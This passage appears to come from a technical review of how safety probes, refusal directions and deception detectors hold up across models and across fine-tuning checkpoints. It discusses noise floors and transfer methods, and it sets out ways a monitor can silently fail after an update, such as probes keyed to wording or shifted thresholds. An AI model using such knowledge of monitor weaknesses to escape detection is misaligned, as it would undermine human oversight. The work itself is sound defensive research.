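A 99% match looks surprising even without a rotation, because autoencoders trained on the same model can learn different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained autoencoders on one model and one dataset, changing only the seed. In an example with 131,000 features from Llama 3 8B, autoencoders with different seeds shared only 30% of their features. The type of autoencoder may matter, since a post by EleutherAI cites earlier work in which the kind that McCann used was quite stable. But even a perfectly stable method wouldn't produce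 matches between two models with different coordinates, because it would return a rotated version of the first model's dictionary for the second.

A high cosine between two models' dictionaries is no evidence of shared features until the analyst has ruled out a shared starting point. This doubt doesn't affect the reconstruction results, which don't depend on comparing decoder vectors.

### Maps between different architectures

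Puri and colleagues translated concepts from Gemma 2 2B into models from other families. Procrustes alignment worked best overall among the five methods they tried. Their most informative test compared translated steering vectors with native ones, computed from examples in the target model, for ten concepts in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. The score is the largest increase in the share of outputs that express the concept, as a percentage of the possible increase.

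| Llama layer | Native vector | Translated vector | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.9 | 19.6 | 2.6 |
| 12 | 48.6 | 38.4 | 2.9 |
| 19 | 51.1 | 36.7 | 1.9 |
| 25 | 34.1 | 28.4 | 2.6 |
| 30 | 38.3 | 37.8 | 2.6 |

Translated vectors trail native ones by 5.6 points on average, and by 14 points at layer 19, where native steering works best. Still, every translated vector does far better than a random one. Since the two models differ in architecture, width and developer, this is good evidence that they represent some concepts in similar ways.

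The results are less impressive for detection, which is what monitoring requires. Puri and colleagues took 100 labelled features of Gemma and tested whether each translated direction could pick out the texts that activate the feature. The average AUROC was 0.81 to 0.86 across the same five Llama layers. Directions this accurate are useful for finding where a concept might be represented, but a detector with this AUROC would miss many cases at a strict false-positive limit.

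The translation also needs a lot of data. Procrustes had the lowest AUROC of the five methods with 1,000 shared texts (0.71) and the highest with 50,000 (0.84). These texts are unlabelled, so they are easy to collect, but a few hundred prompts from a safety benchmark would not be enough.

The ten concepts in the steering test were topics such as gardening, video games, and dogs and cats, so the test doesn't show that refusal or deception would carry over equally well. Topics have characteristic words that any model must learn to predict, while refusal depends heavily on each developer's fine-tuning.

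### A map fitted on tokens

In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) transferred safety-relevant vectors between models of different sizes in the same family. Such models share a tokenizer, so each token has an unembedding vector in each model. The researchers used 100,000 tokens, and no prompts, to fit a linear map from one model's unembeddings to the other's by least squares. They then applied the map to steering vectors from intermediate layers.

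Vectors for seven behaviours, including corrigibility, refusal, sycophancy and survival instinct, were transferred from the 1B and 3B Llama 3 models to the 8B model. On multiple-choice questions, the transferred vectors mostly changed the 8B model's answers in the same way as its own vectors did. In a separate test on GPT-2 models, transferred vectors usually reduced toxic text about as well as the target model's own vectors.

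These results are evidence about sign because the map was fitted on ordinary tokens, not on examples of the behaviours, so it could not have been fitted to turn one corrigibility vector towards the other. The tokens nearest to the transferred vectors are also evidence about sign. After transfer from the 8B to the 3B model, a vector for preferring immediate rewards was close to "simpler" and "immediate", and the negative of a later-layer vector for the same preference was close to "waiting", as in the 3B model's own version.

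The method uses a transformation rule that is correct only for rotations. In the notation of Marconato and colleagues, unembeddings are multiplied by Mᵀ to map them from the first model to the second. A steering vector is added to activations, so it should be multiplied by M⁻¹. The two matrices are equal if M is orthogonal, but otherwise they can give considerably different results. For example, suppose the second model halves the first coordinate of every activation and doubles the first coordinate of every unembedding. The steering vector (1, 1) should then become (0.5, 1), but applying Mᵀ gives (2, 1), which is 37° away.

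Even so, the wrong rule can't reverse the vector, because

(M⁻¹v)·(Mᵀv) = v·v > 0.

This may be one reason the transfers work. It also means their success doesn't show that the models differ only by a rotation.

The models in the Llama test are also closely related. Meta has said it built the 1B and 3B models by pruning the 8B model and training them on outputs of larger ones, so the test doesn't show how well the method would work for independently trained models. Lee and colleagues also don't report a control with shuffled tokens, which would show how much of the effect depends on the map.

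### Replacing coordinates with similarities to anchors

Relative representations avoid fitting a map. An analyst chooses anchor prompts a₁, …, aₖ, runs them through each model, and describes any other activation x by its cosines with the anchors' activations:

r(x) = (cos(x, a₁), …, cos(x, aₖ)).

Rotating the whole space rotates x and the anchors together, so the cosines between them don't change. The description has k numbers regardless of the model's width, and each entry refers to the same prompt in every model. But stretching the space unevenly or shifting the activations does change the cosines, so the method assumes that the models differ by little more than a rotation and a uniform scaling.

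*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) used 48 neutral anchors to move deception probes between Qwen2.5-1.5B, Phi-3-mini and SmolLM2-1.7B. For each of 24 facts, the models answered once honestly and once under a role-play instruction to answer falsely. A probe trained on one model's cosine similarities to the anchors had an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.98 on the other models, with a mean of 0.933. The mean was 0.821 when the test lies also came from a different prompt, a bluffing game.

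The prompts for lies were longer than the prompts for honest answers, so a probe could succeed by detecting length or the presence of an instruction. Nyoma therefore added filler to the honest prompts until the lengths matched. The AUROC for transfer between Qwen and SmolLM2 remained high, at 0.87 to 0.90, but from Qwen to Phi-3 it fell from 0.96 to nearly 0.

The probe ranked almost all the honest answers as more deceptive than the lies. Filler doesn't make an honest answer deceptive, so something other than deception must dominate the probe's score in Phi-3. Nyoma found that the padding had an unusually large effect on that model's activations and treats the case as unresolved. The original length difference or the filler itself could have caused the failure. Either would be a problem for a monitor, because real prompts vary in both length and style.

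The result for Qwen and SmolLM2 is more encouraging, but matching length doesn't remove the instruction to deceive. A stronger control would keep the role-play format and length but ask for true answers. The study also uses only 24 facts, and the probe receives little information about each activation. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the 48 anchors span at most 48 of 1,536 dimensions, or about 3%. A deception signal at right angles to all the anchors would affect the probe's input only indirectly, through the length of x.

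Nyoma also computed a single number that doesn't depend on coordinates. Put the activations of all the tokens in a prompt into a matrix, with singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …. The residual rank is

1 − (σ₁ + … + σ₈) / Σσᵢ,

averaged over layers. It is high when eight directions leave much of the variation unexplained, and it doesn't change under rotation. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-3-mini, it was higher for the lie than for the honest answer on every one of the 92 facts tested. The same held for 20 facts in Qwen2.5-1.5B after length matching.

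Residual rank measures how spread out the activations are, but not what causes the spread. In the 1.5B model, made-up answers given in good faith also had a higher residual rank than honest ones (0.208 against 0.176). Residual rank can therefore rise with uncertainty as well as deception, so interpreting it requires comparison with an honest answer to the same question.

### Comparing scores on common prompts

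If a team has labels for both models, it can compare them without shared coordinates by fitting a separate probe in each, running the same prompts through both, and correlating the probes' scores.

A high correlation can be misleading, because both probes learned to give harmful prompts high scores. Suppose harmful and harmless prompts are equally common and their mean scores are δ standard deviations apart in each model. If the scores have a correlation of ρ within each class, their overall correlation is

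(δ²/4 + ρ) / (δ²/4 + 1).

With δ = 4, two probes whose scores are uncorrelated within each class (ρ = 0) still have an overall correlation of 0.8. The analyst should therefore subtract each class's mean before correlating the scores. If the correlation is still high, the models rank harmful prompts similarly by harmfulness, or at least both probes respond to the same other features of the prompts.

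The common prompts should include conflict prompts, because two truth probes that agree on every honest answer can still give opposite scores when the model lies.

### Comparing angles between concepts

Another approach is to compare how concepts are arranged inside each model. The analyst computes directions for the same k concepts in both models, finds the cosine between every pair within each model, and compares the two sets of k(k − 1)/2 cosines. Rotating either model's activation space does not change these cosines.

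Comparing cosines within each model can also reveal a relative reversal. Suppose harm has cosines of 0.6 with rudeness and 0.5 with refusal in one model, and −0.6 and −0.5 in the other, while rudeness and refusal have a cosine of 0.3 in both. Harm has reversed relative to the other two concepts. Labels must set the sign of each direction beforehand, because flipping one unlabelled axis would produce the same pattern.

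Lee and colleagues made this kind of comparison for tokens instead of concepts. They chose 20,000 tokens, computed the cosine between every pair in each model, and correlated the results across models. The correlation was high for most models within a family, and near 1 for the base and instruction-tuned versions of each Llama 3 model. It was low for the Gemma 2 models and for the input embeddings of the larger Llama 3 models, which have separate input and output vectors. The unembeddings of those larger Llama 3 models matched well. The measure can therefore detect differences, and a team could use it to decide whether to try a map fitted on tokens.

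Two models are more likely to agree by chance when only a few concepts are compared. Ten concepts give 45 cosines, but they are not independent because each direction appears in nine of them. Shuffling the concept names in one model and recomputing the correlation gives a fair baseline for chance agreement. Outlier coordinates can also distort the cosines in one model but not the other.

### Loadings and Tucker's congruence coefficient

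Psychologists compare factors from different groups of people by looking at how the same questionnaire items load on them. The equivalent for language models is to give each model the same n items, such as prompts to play a doctor, a pirate or a spy. In each model, the analyst averages the activations for each role and projects the average onto an axis, which gives n loadings. Both lists of loadings have one entry per role, even if the models' activation spaces have different dimensions.

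Tucker's congruence coefficient is the cosine between two such lists, x and y:

φ = Σ xᵢyᵢ / √(Σxᵢ² · Σyᵢ²).

The usual cut-offs for Tucker's congruence coefficient φ, 0.85 for fair similarity and 0.95 for equality, can be far too low because φ doesn't subtract the mean. For example, four items might have loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 in one model and 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 in the other. The order is reversed and the ordinary correlation is −1, yet φ is 0.94. Subtracting each list's mean first makes φ equal to the correlation, which avoids the problem.

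Flipping either axis reverses the sign of φ. For a principal component, the analyst can set the sign using a role whose position is clear in advance, such as a helpful assistant, and leave that role out of the calculation. The analyst can then check whether the axes agree using the remaining loadings. Components with similar variances may appear in a different order in the two models, so it is safer to compute φ for several pairs of components before concluding that an axis is missing from one model.

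The trait-space monitor of Nghiem and colleagues already uses this kind of description, because each training run has seven trait scores regardless of the model's width. The cosines between its single-model axes and the pooled axis are therefore congruence coefficients over seven items. By the questionnaire cut-offs, Gemma's axis (0.96) counts as equal to the pooled axis, and Qwen's (0.81) is below the threshold for fair similarity.

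The average absolute congruence of two random lists falls from 0.31 with seven loadings to about 0.11 with 50. But real items are rarely independent. A pirate and a smuggler, for example, will load similarly on almost any axis, so 50 roles may provide much less evidence than 50 independent items would. Shuffling whole groups of similar roles, instead of single roles, gives a more realistic estimate of chance congruence.

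## Checkpoints of one model: rotation and estimation noise

A fine-tuned model starts from its parent's weights, so an analyst can compare directions in the two models without fitting a map. But each direction is estimated from a limited set of prompts, and two estimates can differ widely even if the model hasn't changed. The angle between two checkpoints' directions is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much of it is sampling error.

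### What common ancestry provides

Fine-tuning can rotate individual directions but is unlikely to rotate the whole residual stream. Rotating all the weights together leaves the loss unchanged, so the gradient has no component along such a rotation. Adam's update rule and random variation between batches can still cause some drift. Applying LoRA only to the attention matrices limits this drift, because the token embeddings and the final output matrix stay fixed.

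A raw cosine between checkpoints is therefore meaningful, and it is the relevant measure for a frozen probe, which is applied to the new activations in the old coordinates. Fitting a Procrustes map first would remove any overall rotation, including one that makes the frozen probe fail.

### The noise floor

Let δ be the true difference between the class means, with squared length S. An analyst who samples n₁ harmful and n₂ harmless prompts gets δ + e, where e is sampling error. The mean of n independent activations has an expected squared error of T/n, where T is the total variance within a class, summed over all coordinates. The two class means are independent, so the expected squared length of e is

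N = T(1/n₁ + 1/n₂).

Now suppose a second analyst samples new prompts from the same sources and gets δ + e′. The dot product of the two estimates is

(δ + e)·(δ + e′) = S + δ·e′ + e·δ + e·e′.

The errors are independent and average zero, so the last three terms average zero and the expected dot product is S. Each estimate has an expected squared length of S + N. The cosine is therefore about

S / (S + N).

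This is the noise floor, the cosine to expect from fresh prompts when the model has not changed. The table uses S = 4 and T = 400.

| Prompts per class | N | Expected cosine | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 0.33 | 71° |
| 1,000 | 0.8 | 0.83 | 34° |
| 10,000 | 0.08 | 0.98 | 11° |

With 100 prompts per class, an analyst could report that a harm direction had rotated by 71° when it had not changed. Even with 1,000, estimation noise alone produces an angle as large as most of those Tsatsos measured between base models and their successors.

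The same error affects detection much less. If the total variance of 400 consists of 400 coordinates with variance 1, the true direction has an AUROC of 0.92. A direction estimated from 1,000 prompts per class has an AUROC of about 0.90, and one estimated from 100 per class has about 0.79. Two teams with 1,000 prompts per class each could therefore build almost equally good detectors whose directions are 34° apart.

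For two checkpoints, let c be the cosine between their true directions, and let r₁ and r₂ be their values of S/(S + N). With independent prompts, the expected cosine between the estimated directions is c√(r₁r₂). Fine-tuning can lower it without any rotation by bringing the classes closer together. With 1,000 prompts per class and no rotation, reducing S from 4 to 1 in the second checkpoint lowers the expected cosine from 0.83 to 0.68.

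### Shared prompts, split halves and the bootstrap

Most studies run the same prompts through both checkpoints, which removes the downward bias but can introduce the opposite one. If harmful prompts in the sample happen to be longer or more formal than harmless ones, both checkpoints will usually represent that accident in a similar way. Let ρ be the correlation between the two errors. If S and N are the same in both checkpoints, the expected cosine is about

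(cS + ρN) / (S + N).

In an unchanged model both c and ρ are 1, so the cosine is exactly 1 however few prompts the analyst used. Now suppose fine-tuning rotates the true harm direction by 90° and leaves the representation of everything else unchanged. With 100 prompts per class in the earlier example, c is 0 and ρ is close to 1, so the cosine is 8/12 = 0.67, and the shared noise would make a complete change look moderate.

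Splitting the prompts in half avoids both biases. The analyst computes a direction from each half in each checkpoint, then takes the cosine between directions from opposite halves, both within each checkpoint and between the two. If the cosine is 0.20 within each checkpoint and 0.15 between them, dividing 0.15 by √(0.20 × 0.20) gives an estimated true cosine of 0.75, or an angle of about 41°. Averaging over many random splits makes the estimate more stable, but it remains unreliable if the within-checkpoint cosine is close to zero.

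Bootstrap figures need a similar adjustment. A resampled direction contains the original sampling error plus about as much new error, so its expected cosine b with the full-sample direction is

b = √((S + N) / (S + 2N)).

In the example with 100 prompts per class, the bootstrap cosine b is 0.77, compared with 0.33 for fresh prompts. Rearranging gives an expected cosine of 2 − 1/b² for fresh prompts. Bootstrap cosines of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.8 therefore correspond to expected fresh-prompt cosines of 0.89, 0.77 and 0.44.

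*The Geometric Canary* (Raju, 2026) defines the stability of a linear discriminant as the average of |ŵ·ŵ⁽ᵇ⁾|, where ŵ is estimated from the full sample and ŵ⁽ᵇ⁾ from a resample. This score has the same optimistic bias, and taking the absolute value hides sign reversals.

Measured refusal directions are usually much more stable than the made-up example. *RAS* (2026), which scores safety by alignment with a refusal direction, built the direction from five different prompt sets in one model. The ten pairs of directions had a mean cosine of 0.939, with a standard deviation of 0.037. If the sets don't overlap, this directly estimates the noise floor, and noise could explain a 20° turn measured with new prompts. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* computed a refusal direction from each of 100 small random samples and compared it with a reference direction. The mean cosine was 0.96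 and the lowest was 0.90.

These results apply to contrasts with a large gap between the class means. A direction for subtle deception may have a much smaller S, so a team shouldn't use the noise floor from a refusal study for it.

### Refusal directions during fine-tuning

In *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (September 2025), Du, Fan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 models for ten epochs on reasoning and dialogue data. At each checkpoint, they recomputed the refusal direction as a difference of means and took its cosine with the original. The direction drifted throughout training, most sharply in the first epoch. Drift tended to increase with depth in the Llama models and was greatest in the middle layers of Qwen2, but the direction moved considerably in the deep layers of every model.

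Sampling error alone doesn't explain a cosine that keeps falling across checkpoints. With fresh prompts for each checkpoint, noise would lower the cosine immediately and then leave it roughly flat. With the same prompts, the cosine would fall only as the activations changed. A continued fall is therefore good evidence that training changed the model, although its size may also reflect changes in other features that happened to differ between the two prompt sets.

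Du and colleagues suspected that this drift makes models less safe, so during training they penalised changes in tokens' projections onto the original refusal direction at each layer. A moderate penalty reduced both the drift and the loss of safety without hurting task performance, while a strong one improved safety further but reduced task performance. This supports their explanation but doesn't establish it, because the penalty constrains the activations directly as well as the direction computed from them. An equally strong penalty on control directions would show whether protecting refusal in particular matters.

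The training method also affects the direction. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful requests by three methods: ordinary supervised fine-tuning, supervised fine-tuning with written reasoning before the decision, and ORPO, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In all three models, the directions from ordinary fine-tuning and ORPO were closer to each other than either was to the direction from training with reasoning.

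The consistency across models is convincing, particularly since ORPO used 11,179 prompts and the other methods used 20,000. The cause may be simpler than a different refusal mechanism. If the activations come from the end of the prompt, the models trained with reasoning are about to start reasoning at that point, while the others are about to refuse or comply.

Nguyen and colleagues used 256 pairs of prompts and found bootstrap cosines above 0.9, except in the early and middle layers of the trained Qwen3-8B models, where they were 0.7 to 0.8. If they compared each resample with the full-sample direction, directions estimated from fresh prompts would agree much less in those layers. This uncertainty weakens one of their comparisons between architectures, in which the reasoning-trained Qwen model did not converge with the others in the middle layers.

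### Public fine-tunes and safety loss

Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, measured how far refusal directions had moved in models published by others. They compared the refusal directions of eight relatives of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with that model's own and found cosines from 0.18 to 1.00. For four fine-tunes of Qwen3-1.7B, the cosines ranged from 0.71 to 0.98.

The models' ancestry makes the Llama range less surprising. One of the eight is the pretrained model from which Meta made the instruct version. Its weights at the measured layer differ from the instruct model's by 18.3%, and its cosine is 0.40. The models with cosines of 0.18 and 0.41 also differ from the instruct model by 18.3%, so their developers probably started from the pretrained model rather than the instruct model. The other five cosines range from 0.86 to 1.00. An analyst should therefore check which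 checkpoint a model came from before interpreting its angle as drift.

Han and Takahashi also measured how much each model had deteriorated on average across four areas: harmful requests, cyber misuse, over-refusal and general ability. The rank correlation between this average and the cosine was about −0.23 across the 12 models, so lower cosines were only weakly associated with greater deterioration. For Llama alone, the correlation was about −0.45.

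The average mixes safety with unrelated abilities, but the results for safety alone are inconsistent. The published scores for harmful requests give a rank correlation of about −0.83 for the eight Llama models, where those whose refusal direction had moved most tended to lose the most safety. This figure depends heavily on the pretrained model and one of its probable descendants, which had the two largest losses. The correlation for the four Qwen models is +0.80, with the models whose direction had moved least tending to lose the most safety, though four models are too few to show a trend.

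The choice of layer can also determine the result. In a supplementary test on Qwen3.5-27B, one model trained as a jailbreak had a cosine of 1.00 but had deteriorated by 3.8 points on average. Its developer had changed only layers 48 to 63, so the refusal direction, which the study read at layer 28, could not have changed. More generally, Han and Takahashi found that changing the layer or the token pooling method could shift a model's cosine by about 0.5.

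### Similar rotations with opposite effects

A controlled experiment shows why the angle predicts safety so poorly. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on code generation, German summaries and science questions, one task after another. Some runs used only these tasks, while others mixed in 500 safety examples. The training targets for those examples were either supplied refusals and helpful answers (replay) or the original model's output scores (distillation).

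The table gives averages over three task orders. Harmful compliance is the share of HarmBench requests that the model answered harmfully.

| Model | Training | Cosine with original refusal direction | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | None | 1 | 52.1% |
| Mistral-7B | Tasks only | 0.737 | 69.6% |
| Mistral-7B | Replay | 0.718 | 1.0% |
| Mistral-7B | Distillation | 0.976 | 46.7% |
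| Llama-3-8B | None | 1 | 5.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | Tasks only | 0.891 | 38.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | Replay | 0.827 | 1.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | Distillation | 0.995 | 4.9% |

In Mistral, training on tasks alone and training with replay rotated the refusal direction by almost the same amount, but training on tasks alone made the model more compliant, while replay made it refuse nearly every harmful request. Replay also increased refusals of harmless but alarming-sounding requests from 13.0% to 66.4%. Distillation preserved the direction, along with much of the original model's willingness to comply with harmful requests.

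The extracted direction can also stop controlling the behaviour it is named after. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado removed each model's own refusal direction from its activations. In Llama, this eliminated 71% of refusals after distillation but only 6% after replay. A monitor tracking this direction at the same layer would miss most of what makes the replay-trained model refuse.

The cosines come from 112 harmful prompts from OR-Bench and 112 harmless ones from XSTest, so the direction may partly reflect stylistic differences between the datasets. Because the original and new directions use the same prompts, even a cosine of 0.995 doesn't show that 112 prompts per class estimate refusal accurately. In Mistral, training on tasks alone also shortened the difference of means from 2.89 to 2.08, which makes any sampling error relatively larger. These problems affect the exact angles more than the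 main finding, because the contrast in behaviour is large.

### Conflicting results after reinforcement learning

*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) reports a much larger rotation after reinforcement learning, but for a direction unrelated to safety. Nabi computed the direction from the difference between 200 reasoning problems and 200 factual questions, both in Qwen3-0.6B and in a public checkpoint trained with GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method. The cosine between the two directions averaged 0.453 over 28 layers, with a minimum of 0.173. Refitted probes still separated the two kinds of question with an AUROC of 1.00.

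Sampling error is unlikely to be the main cause. Both models were given the same questions, and the activations for individual questions changed too. The average cosine similarity between the two models' activations for the same question fell from 0.987 at the first layer to 0.489 at the last. This comparison doesn't use labels or class means.

It is harder to tell whether reinforcement learning caused the change. Nabi didn't train the checkpoint, and Qwen3-0.6B exists in both a pretrained and a post-trained version. If the checkpoint's developer started from a different version than the one Nabi compared it with, the rotation includes the effect of Qwen's own post-training. The study also ran the original model through a custom implementation, so it would be useful to run identical weights through both pipelines to check whether the implementation contributes to the difference.

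In a preliminary run, Tsatsos found almost no change in reinforcement-learning checkpoints of four larger models. The activations for individual prompts had an average cosine of at least 0.9998 with the base model's, the safety directions had a cosine of at least 0.999, and the AUROC of the frozen probe changed by at most 0.002. Distilled models in the same run had activation cosines of only 0.79 to 0.96. Tsatsos dropped the reinforcement-learning checkpoints from the main study because they had changed too little to be used to test whether a probe still works after a model changes.

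The two results are compatible because they concern different checkpoints, training recipes and properties. Together they show that knowing a model went through reinforcement learning isn't enough to predict how far its directions moved.

Nabi's perfect AUROC comes from refitted probes, so it also doesn't show whether the old direction still works. The old direction might still separate the classes well. Suppose the classes are round clouds whose means are ten standard deviations apart in the new model. If the old direction has a cosine of 0.45 with the line between the means, the means are still 4.5 standard deviations apart along it, which gives an AUROC of about 0.999.

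### Frozen probes on distilled and instruction-tuned models

Tsatsos's main study, from October 2026, tested frozen probes directly. Tsatsos trained logistic-regression probes on four base models to detect unsafe requests, using XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts in which both classes contain alarming words. For example, one safe prompt asks how to kill a Python process. Tsatsos then applied each frozen probe to a DeepSeek-R1 distilled version and the developer's instruction-tuned version of the same base model. Training used seven groups of prompts at a time and testing used the eighth, so the training data excluded the test group's particular kinds of wording.

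The table gives the angle between the safety directions and the change in AUROC when the base model's probe moved to the successor.

| Base model | Distilled: angle | Distilled: AUROC change | Instruction-tuned: angle | Instruction-tuned: AUROC change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 34.9° | −0.003 | 33.6° | −0.006 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.1° | −0.011 | 24.2° | +0.017 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 31.2° | +0.003 | 17.4° | +0.027 |
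| Qwen2.5-32B | 30.5° | +0.010 | 17.1° | +0.006 |

The base probes started at AUROCs of 0.878 to 0.931 and lost almost nothing on average. On OR-Bench prompts, which were not used in training, the changes ranged from −0.015 to +0.053.

Tsatsos also asked whether safety had moved more than other properties, using 38 control directions. Of these, 35 came from the different ways of dividing the eight prompt groups into two sets of four. The other three were based on prompt length, whether the prompt began with "How", and whether it contained a capitalised word after the first. Under distillation, the safety direction turned more than all 35 group-based controls in three families and less than all of them in the fourth, but the cosines differed by only about 0.01. The prompt-length direction turned more than the safety direction in every family.

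The controls show that a rotation of 30° to 35° is normal for these distilled models and is not evidence of targeted damage to safety. Sampling error doesn't explain the rotation, because a noise-corrected cosine computed over 200 random splits was within 0.03 of the ordinary cosine for every direction.

The AUROC stayed so stable partly because it changes slowly when it is already high. A probe at 0.93 that loses 10% of its separation between the classes falls only to about 0.91. It also helped that the classes were slightly easier to separate in the successors. In all eight cases, a new probe trained on the successor scored higher on it than the base model's probe did on the base model.

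The frozen probes also kept more of the available separation than the angle suggested. Tsatsos measured separation by d′, the distance between the two classes' mean scores in standard deviations. If the scores in each class are normal with equal spread, then

AUROC = Φ(d′/√2), so d′ = √2 Φ⁻¹(AUROC),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. For two equally round clouds, a probe at an angle θ to the line between their means keeps a share cos θ of the separation. The distilled models' angles predict shares of 82% to 86%, but the frozen probes kept 88% to 98% of what a new probe achieved.

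Real activations vary more in some directions than in others, so cos θ can misstate how much separation an old probe keeps. Suppose the classes differ by (1, 0) in the base model and by (1, 0.7) in the successor, a turn of 35°. The old probe uses only the first coordinate, where the gap is still 1. If both coordinates have a standard deviation of 1 within each class, the best new probe achieves a separation of 1.22, and the old one keeps 82% of it, as cos θ predicts. If the second coordinate has a standard deviation of 2, it adds little useful information, so the best new probe achieves only 1.06 and the old one keeps 94% of that.

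The formula therefore underestimates the share kept when much of the rotation goes into noisy directions at right angles to the probe. Tsatsos gives a similar explanation but treats the pattern as exploratory. The pattern appeared in all four distilled models (p = 0.035, from four values), but in the instruction-tuned models the share kept was above the prediction twice and below it twice.

The transfer result itself warrants some caution. Any two test rounds shared six of their seven training groups, so the confidence intervals are too narrow, and even the reported intervals include a loss of up to 0.045 for a distilled model. Averages can also hide failures on particular kinds of prompts. When Tsatsos used one fixed layer, the Llama probe's AUROC on prompts about historical events fell by 0.125 after distillation.

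Part of the stability may come from the wording of the prompts, which is the same for every model. A classifier given only the text had an AUROC of 0.73 on XSTest and 0.64 on OR-Bench. The base probes scored 0.15 to 0.20 higher on XSTest, but as little as 0.03 higher on OR-Bench. A probe that mostly detects words could keep working after an update that changed how the model represents harm.

Comparing the probes' weights directly would have suggested a larger change. In raw coordinates, the base model's probe and the distilled model's new probe had average cosines of only 0.67 to 0.77. Tsatsos doesn't interpret these figures as rotation because he didn't measure how much two probes trained on the same model differ. Mehrafarin and Konstas found cosines as low as 0.82 even between probes trained on overlapping data from one model.

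Raju found that measures of overall geometry can raise false alarms too. In tests with artificial LoRA changes, Procrustes distance signalled drift in 38.7% of the cases where accuracy had fallen by less than one percentage point. Raju's own measure, which compares distances between prompts, did so in 6.5% of them. The two measures have different scales, so the gap depends partly on where each alarm threshold is set.

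### Two checkpoints from one pretraining run

Pretraining changes a model far more than most fine-tuning. McCann compared step 3,000 of a Pythia-70m run with the final step, 143,000, at layer 3. A sparse autoencoder trained on one checkpoint had an explained variance of −0.86 on the other's raw activations, worse than predicting the mean. After a Procrustes rotation R, the explained variance rose to 0.73, compared with 0.907 on the autoencoder's own checkpoint. The distance between R and the identity matrix was 16.81.

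McCann correctly describes this as roughly half the distance of 32 between separately trained models, but then wrongly treats half the distance as half the volume, saying that drift during training covers about 50% of the rotation group's volume. Since ‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2 tr R, the trace of R is 512 − 16.81²/2 ≈ 371. Dividing by 512 gives an average cosine of 0.72 between a direction and its rotated version, so a typical direction turned by about 44°. The trace of a random rotation stays within a few units of zero, so rotations as close to the identity as this one make up practically none of the group.

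Even 0.72 may understate the agreement, because a Procrustes fit is arbitrary where the activations don't vary. In McCann's bracket-checking model, for example, the distance at the input between steps 30,000 and 58,000 was 10.4 in 64 dimensions, which implies an average cosine of 0.16. Yet the old autoencoder still explained at least 90% of the variance there without any rotation. The inputs consist of nine meaningful tokens and six positional coordinates, so they occupy at most 15 dimensions and leave R undetermined in the other 49. If R were the identity in those 15 dimensions and random in the rest, the distance would be about 9.9, close to the measured 10.4.

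Pythia's activations are much richer, and the failure of the raw autoencoder shows that they changed substantially. A control that corrected only the mean and overall scale would show how much of the recovery requires a rotation. The earlier checkpoint comes from 2% of the way through training, so the result is little evidence about two neighbouring releases. McCann acknowledges that it is a single data point and that a curve over many steps, layers and seeds would be stronger evidence.

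## Keeping a monitor after a model update

The angle between two checkpoints' directions is a poor predictor of whether an old probe still works, so a team has to test the probe itself. One test isn't enough, because an update can damage a monitor in three ways.

### Information, ranking and operating point

| What the monitor needs | Test on the updated model | Labelled prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
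| Information: the activations still distinguish harmful from harmless prompts | AUROC of a refitted probe | Both classes, for training and testing |
| Ranking: the old score still puts harmful prompts above harmless ones | AUROC of the frozen probe | Both classes, for testing only |
| Operating point: the old threshold still flags the intended share of each class | False-positive and true-positive rates at the frozen threshold | Harmless prompts for the first rate, harmful ones for the second |

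A rotation can stop the monitor's scores from ranking harmful prompts above harmless ones, even if the activations still contain the information needed to separate them. If all the scores shift instead, the ranking can stay perfect while the error rates at the old threshold change. A stable false-positive rate is weak evidence by itself that the monitor still works. If an update turned the score into pure noise with the same distribution that harmless prompts had before, a monitor set to flag 1% of harmless prompts would still do so, but it would also catch only 1% of harmful ones.

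### What frozen and refitted probes measure

A frozen probe measures how well the old weights work on the new activations. A refitted probe measures the same for the best weights that training can find. If the frozen probe does worse, the two scores aren't enough to attribute the refitted probe's drop in performance to lost information and the remaining gap to rotation, because different changes can produce the same pair of scores.

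Suppose the mean activations for harmful and harmless prompts differ by 2 along the first coordinate of a two-dimensional activation, and each coordinate has independent noise with standard deviation 1. The probe reads the first coordinate and has an AUROC of 0.92. The table shows four possible updates.

| What the update did | Gap between class means | Frozen AUROC | Refitted AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
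| Turned the harm direction by 60° | (1, 1.73) | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Halved the old signal and added a new one | (1, 1.73) | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Added 1.73 times the second coordinate's noise to the first | (2, 0) | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Halved the old signal | (1, 0) | 0.76 | 0.76 |

The top two rows describe the same activations. Suppose the old signal was the intent of a request and the new one is the presence of alarming words. The model has then lost half its signal about intent, but a refitted probe scores as well as before on any test set where alarming words coincide with harm. In the third row, the difference of means hasn't rotated. The frozen probe fails because, unlike a refitted probe, it can't subtract the new interference. The two probes score the same only in the bottom row, where the loss of information is easiest to see.

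Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, compared frozen and refitted probes during GRPO training with a reward for code. Each prompt pairs several names with tasks, adds distracting text and asks for the task that belongs to one name. The probe has to recover that task from the activations, so it isn't a safety monitor. Accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714 for a probe frozen at the base checkpoint and to 0.792 for probes refitted at each checkpoint.

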